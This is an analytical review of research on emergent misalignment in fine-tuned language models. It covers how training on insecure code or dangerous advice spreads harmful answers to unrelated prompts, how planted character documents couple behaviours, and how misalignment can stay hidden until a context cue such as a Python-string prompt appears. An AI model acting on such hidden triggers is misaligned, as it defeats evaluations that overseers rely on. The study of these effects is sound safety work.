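Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf studied emergent misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Emergent misalignment means that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf tested whether a fixed amount of bad data has a larger effect when it covers several fields.

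One explanation is that the model treats its training data as evidence about who is writing. If so, the fields should reinforce each other, because bad advice in medicine, finance and sports suggests a reckless author more strongly than bad advice in medicine alone. The other explanation is that each dataset changes some weights that happen to affect unrelated behaviour, and these changes add up.

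The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and four kinds of data: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The comparison had four steps:

1. Train a model on all four fields together, with about 230,000 tokens split evenly between them.
2. Train a separate adapter on each field, using the same quarter of the data that the field contributed to the mixture.
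3. Add the four adapters' weight changes, with no further training.
4. Train a model on four harmless datasets with the same total size and the same split.

The response variable was the log-probability that a model assigned to prewritten misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf measured its rise from the untouched model in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. An answer's log-probability is summed over all its tokens, so it can change by more than 100 nats. Nadaf also measured the rise for prewritten aligned answers to the same questions.

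| Model | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on all four bad datasets** | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| **Sum of four separate adapters** | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| **Trained on four harmless datasets** | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

The separate adapters raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 108.6 nats for code, 117.9 for medicine, 122.8 for finance and 122.9 for sports. If these effects added up, joint training would have raised it by 472 nats. The actual rise was only 128, so the interaction is −344 nats. Nadaf does not count this as evidence against reinforcement, because the response saturates. Using four times as much data from a single field gave rises of only 112 to 121 nats, and no model in the experiment came close to 472.

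The baseline also matters, because measuring effects from a model trained on harmless data removes nearly all of the apparent interaction. Harmless training alone gives a rise of 115 nats, so most of each adapter's effect has nothing to do with bad advice, and the additive prediction counts this general effect four times. Relative to the harmless model, the four effects are −6.6, +2.7, +7.6 and +7.7 nats, or about 11 in total. The jointly trained model is 13 nats above the same baseline, so the interaction is only about +2 nats. This estimate is rough, because any error in the harmless baseline counts three times, and harmless data from one field might have a different effect from harmless data from four.

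The jointly trained model scored 12.6 nats higher than the model made by summing the four separately trained adapters (interval 9.3 to 16.0). Both models' scores saturate in the same way, so this comparison avoids the impossible target of 472. If joint training only added up the four separate weight changes, the two models would be identical. Nadaf concludes that the fields reinforce each other during training.

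Another possible explanation is overshooting: the combined weight change could have been too large, since the summed adapters scored lower than three of the four adapters did individually. Nadaf argues that the effect lost by adding adapters cannot explain a positive excess. However, the excess is the joint model's score minus the summed model's score, so anything that lowers the summed model's score makes the excess larger. Testing the sum at several smaller scales would show whether a smaller weight change scores higher.

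**Comparison with harmless training.** The model trained on bad advice scored 13.0 nats higher than the one trained on harmless data, with an interval from 8.5 to 17.5. This removes the general effect of training on varied material. What remains is the effect of bad advice when there are four fields, which is a simple effect. To find out whether bad advice matters more with four fields than with one, the experimenter would also need a model trained on harmless data from one field. The interaction would then be

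(bad, four fields − harmless, four fields) − (bad, one field − harmless, one field)

The results of 12.6 and 13.0 agree because the two scores being subtracted, 115.6 and 115.2, happen to be almost equal, so the results do not independently confirm each other.

### The sign depends on the readout

The difference between joint training and the summed adapters changes sign when the response variable also includes the aligned answers. Every fine-tuned model made these answers more probable too, and the summed adapters raised their probability least. When the rise for aligned answers is subtracted from the rise for misaligned answers, joint training scores 9.2 nats below the summed adapters (interval −12.9 to −5.4). The comparison with harmless training stays positive but falls from 13.0 to 6.3 nats.

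Nadaf chose the misaligned answers as the main measure before running the experiment, so the choice could not depend on which sign looked better. But a model that makes both misaligned and aligned answers more probable has not necessarily become more likely to give a misaligned one. The difference in probability between the two is arguably closer to what users would experience, and by that measure the model with summed adapters is more misaligned.

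The excess of 12.6 nats is also small. It is about a tenth of the total rise and well below the threshold Nadaf had set for a substantial interaction, which was 40% of one field's effect, or roughly 47 nats. When Nadaf combined only two fields, finance and sports gave an excess of 6.0 nats, and the two tested pairs that included code each gave about zero.

Judged answers do not confirm the reinforcement either. A judge marked 26.9% of the four-field model's answers as misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for single-field models (p = 0.15). The model trained on code and finance alone reached 41.0%. The model trained on harmless data reached only 1.0%, which confirms that the content of the data matters.

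The judged rates look below-additive in percentage points. Adding four effects of about 15 points gives a rate of roughly 60%, and treating the fields as independent causes gives at least 49%. Both predictions assume that the single-field models were trained on the same quarter-sized datasets as in the comparison above. A below-additive result is unsurprising because the four fields promote the same trait. Adapters trained on three of the fields changed the model's activations in nearly the same direction, scoring 0.90 on an index where matched random adapters scored 0.11. The study is therefore more like splitting one steering vector into parts than combining different traits, such as eagerness to please and overconfidence.

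All these results come from one model. The training run is the experimental unit, and each quarter-sized single-field dataset had only one run. The results show that joint training and adding adapters can differ in effect, but not which usually has the larger effect. Emergent misalignment also doesn't appear reliably in open-weight models. Nadaf cites work in which it largely failed to reproduce, and found that training on insecure code produced no more judged misalignment than training on the same code presented as teaching material.

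### When training one trait brings out another

Fine-tuning a model on one trait can unintentionally change others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how this happens in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. If highly rewarded answers also tend to be formal, for example, training can make the model more formal even though the reward ignores formality. The paper describes the change with a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait between generations. A trait becomes more common if individuals with more of it tend to leave more offspring, whether or not the trait helps them. Hitchhiking is crosstalk caused by a correlation in the model's answers, rather than an interaction between traits.

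Links of this kind between traits are sometimes called trait entanglement. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such links deliberately and reported all four cells. They wrote documents about fictitious characters with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Some models trained on these documents, some trained on example answers showing only the first behaviour, and some trained on the documents and then on the answers. The response was how often the model showed the second behaviour:

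| | No training on example answers | Trained on example answers |
|---|---|---|
| **No training on documents** | 0% | 0% |
| **Trained on documents** | 0% | 23% to 93% |

Across three characters and two models, the interaction ranges from 23 to 93 percentage points. It is between two kinds of *training*, not between Ducky's two behaviours. The link between the behaviours is crosstalk, since training on the duck style changes how often the model discourages friendships. The experiment shows that earlier training can determine how much crosstalk there is. To test whether the two behaviours interact, the experimenter would have to train on each separately and on both together.

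The 0% rates make it hard to tell whether the effects interact in log-odds. Each rate comes from 100 answers, so a true rate of 3% could be measured as 0%. If the true rate were 0.1% for the untouched model and 3% after either kind of training alone, adding the effects in log-odds would predict a joint rate of 49%. The effects of the two kinds of training could then be additive on that scale.

A further control makes this explanation less likely. Hahm and colleagues took models trained on the documents and trained them on similar behaviours that the documents did not link to the character. For example, when the character likes owls and acacia trees, they trained the model to prefer cats or eagles. The character's second behaviour, such as preferring acacias, then appeared in 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after training the same model on the character's first behaviour. For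 log-odds to add, training a model without the documents to prefer owls would have to make a preference for acacias much more likely than training it to prefer cats does, which is hard to believe. However, the instructions for writing this character's documents also specified that anyone who prefers a different animal prefers a different tree, so the documents may have taught part of the contrast directly.

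The links also worked without the second round of training. After training on the documents, a prompt asking for the first behaviour brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character, compared with 0% without the documents. Steering towards the first behaviour also brought out the second, even after Hahm and colleagues removed the overlap between the two steering vectors. This agrees with the steering studies in which orthogonal vectors still had crosstalk.

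Links between traits can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. The equivalent rates for the other two characters were 71% and 100%. Crosstalk could therefore occur between two traits that never appear together in the training data.

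### Context as a third factor

A fine-tuned trait may appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rates were below 2.1% on ordinary questions and 31.2% with the system prompt. If a model trained only on the harmless conversations gives almost no misaligned answers with either prompt, the interaction between training and context is about 22 percentage points for GPT-4o and 29 to 31 for GPT-4.1.

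The cue can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. Further training on harmless data doesn't reliably remove the misalignment. Some models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations passed the ordinary tests but were still misaligned when a prompt contained code-related cues.

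An experiment with two traits can miss an interaction for the same reason. These invented rates are for models trained on eagerness to please (A), overconfidence (B), or both:

| Test prompts | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlike the training data** | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 0 |
| **Like the training data for A** | 10% | 50% | 15% | 75% | +20 |

An experimenter who used only the first kind of prompt would conclude that the traits are weak and additive. Making context a factor means testing every model on three kinds of prompt: those that resemble A's data, those that resemble B's data, and those that resemble neither. This requires more answers but no more training runs. The two interactions in the table differ by 20 points, which is the three-way interaction between A, B and context.

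The amount of data may matter less than the cue. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose only from 22.3% to 25.0% when the share of insecure code in the training data rose from 20% to 90%. On some questions the rate fell as the share increased, which Dubiński and colleagues confirmed with six training runs at each of three shares. Halving a trait's share of the data to make room for another trait may therefore weaken it very little when the prompt contains its cue, but make it disappear otherwise.

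This complicates the earlier advice to add neutral data to the single-trait models' training sets so that all models train for the same length of time. If the neutral data look different from the trait data, the model can learn to show the trait only on inputs that resemble the trait data. A better design uses the same training questions for every model and changes only the answers. The control model trains on neutral answers, each single-trait model on answers that show one trait, and the joint model on answers that show both. All four models then train on the same number of examples, and the questions contain no cue about which trait to show.
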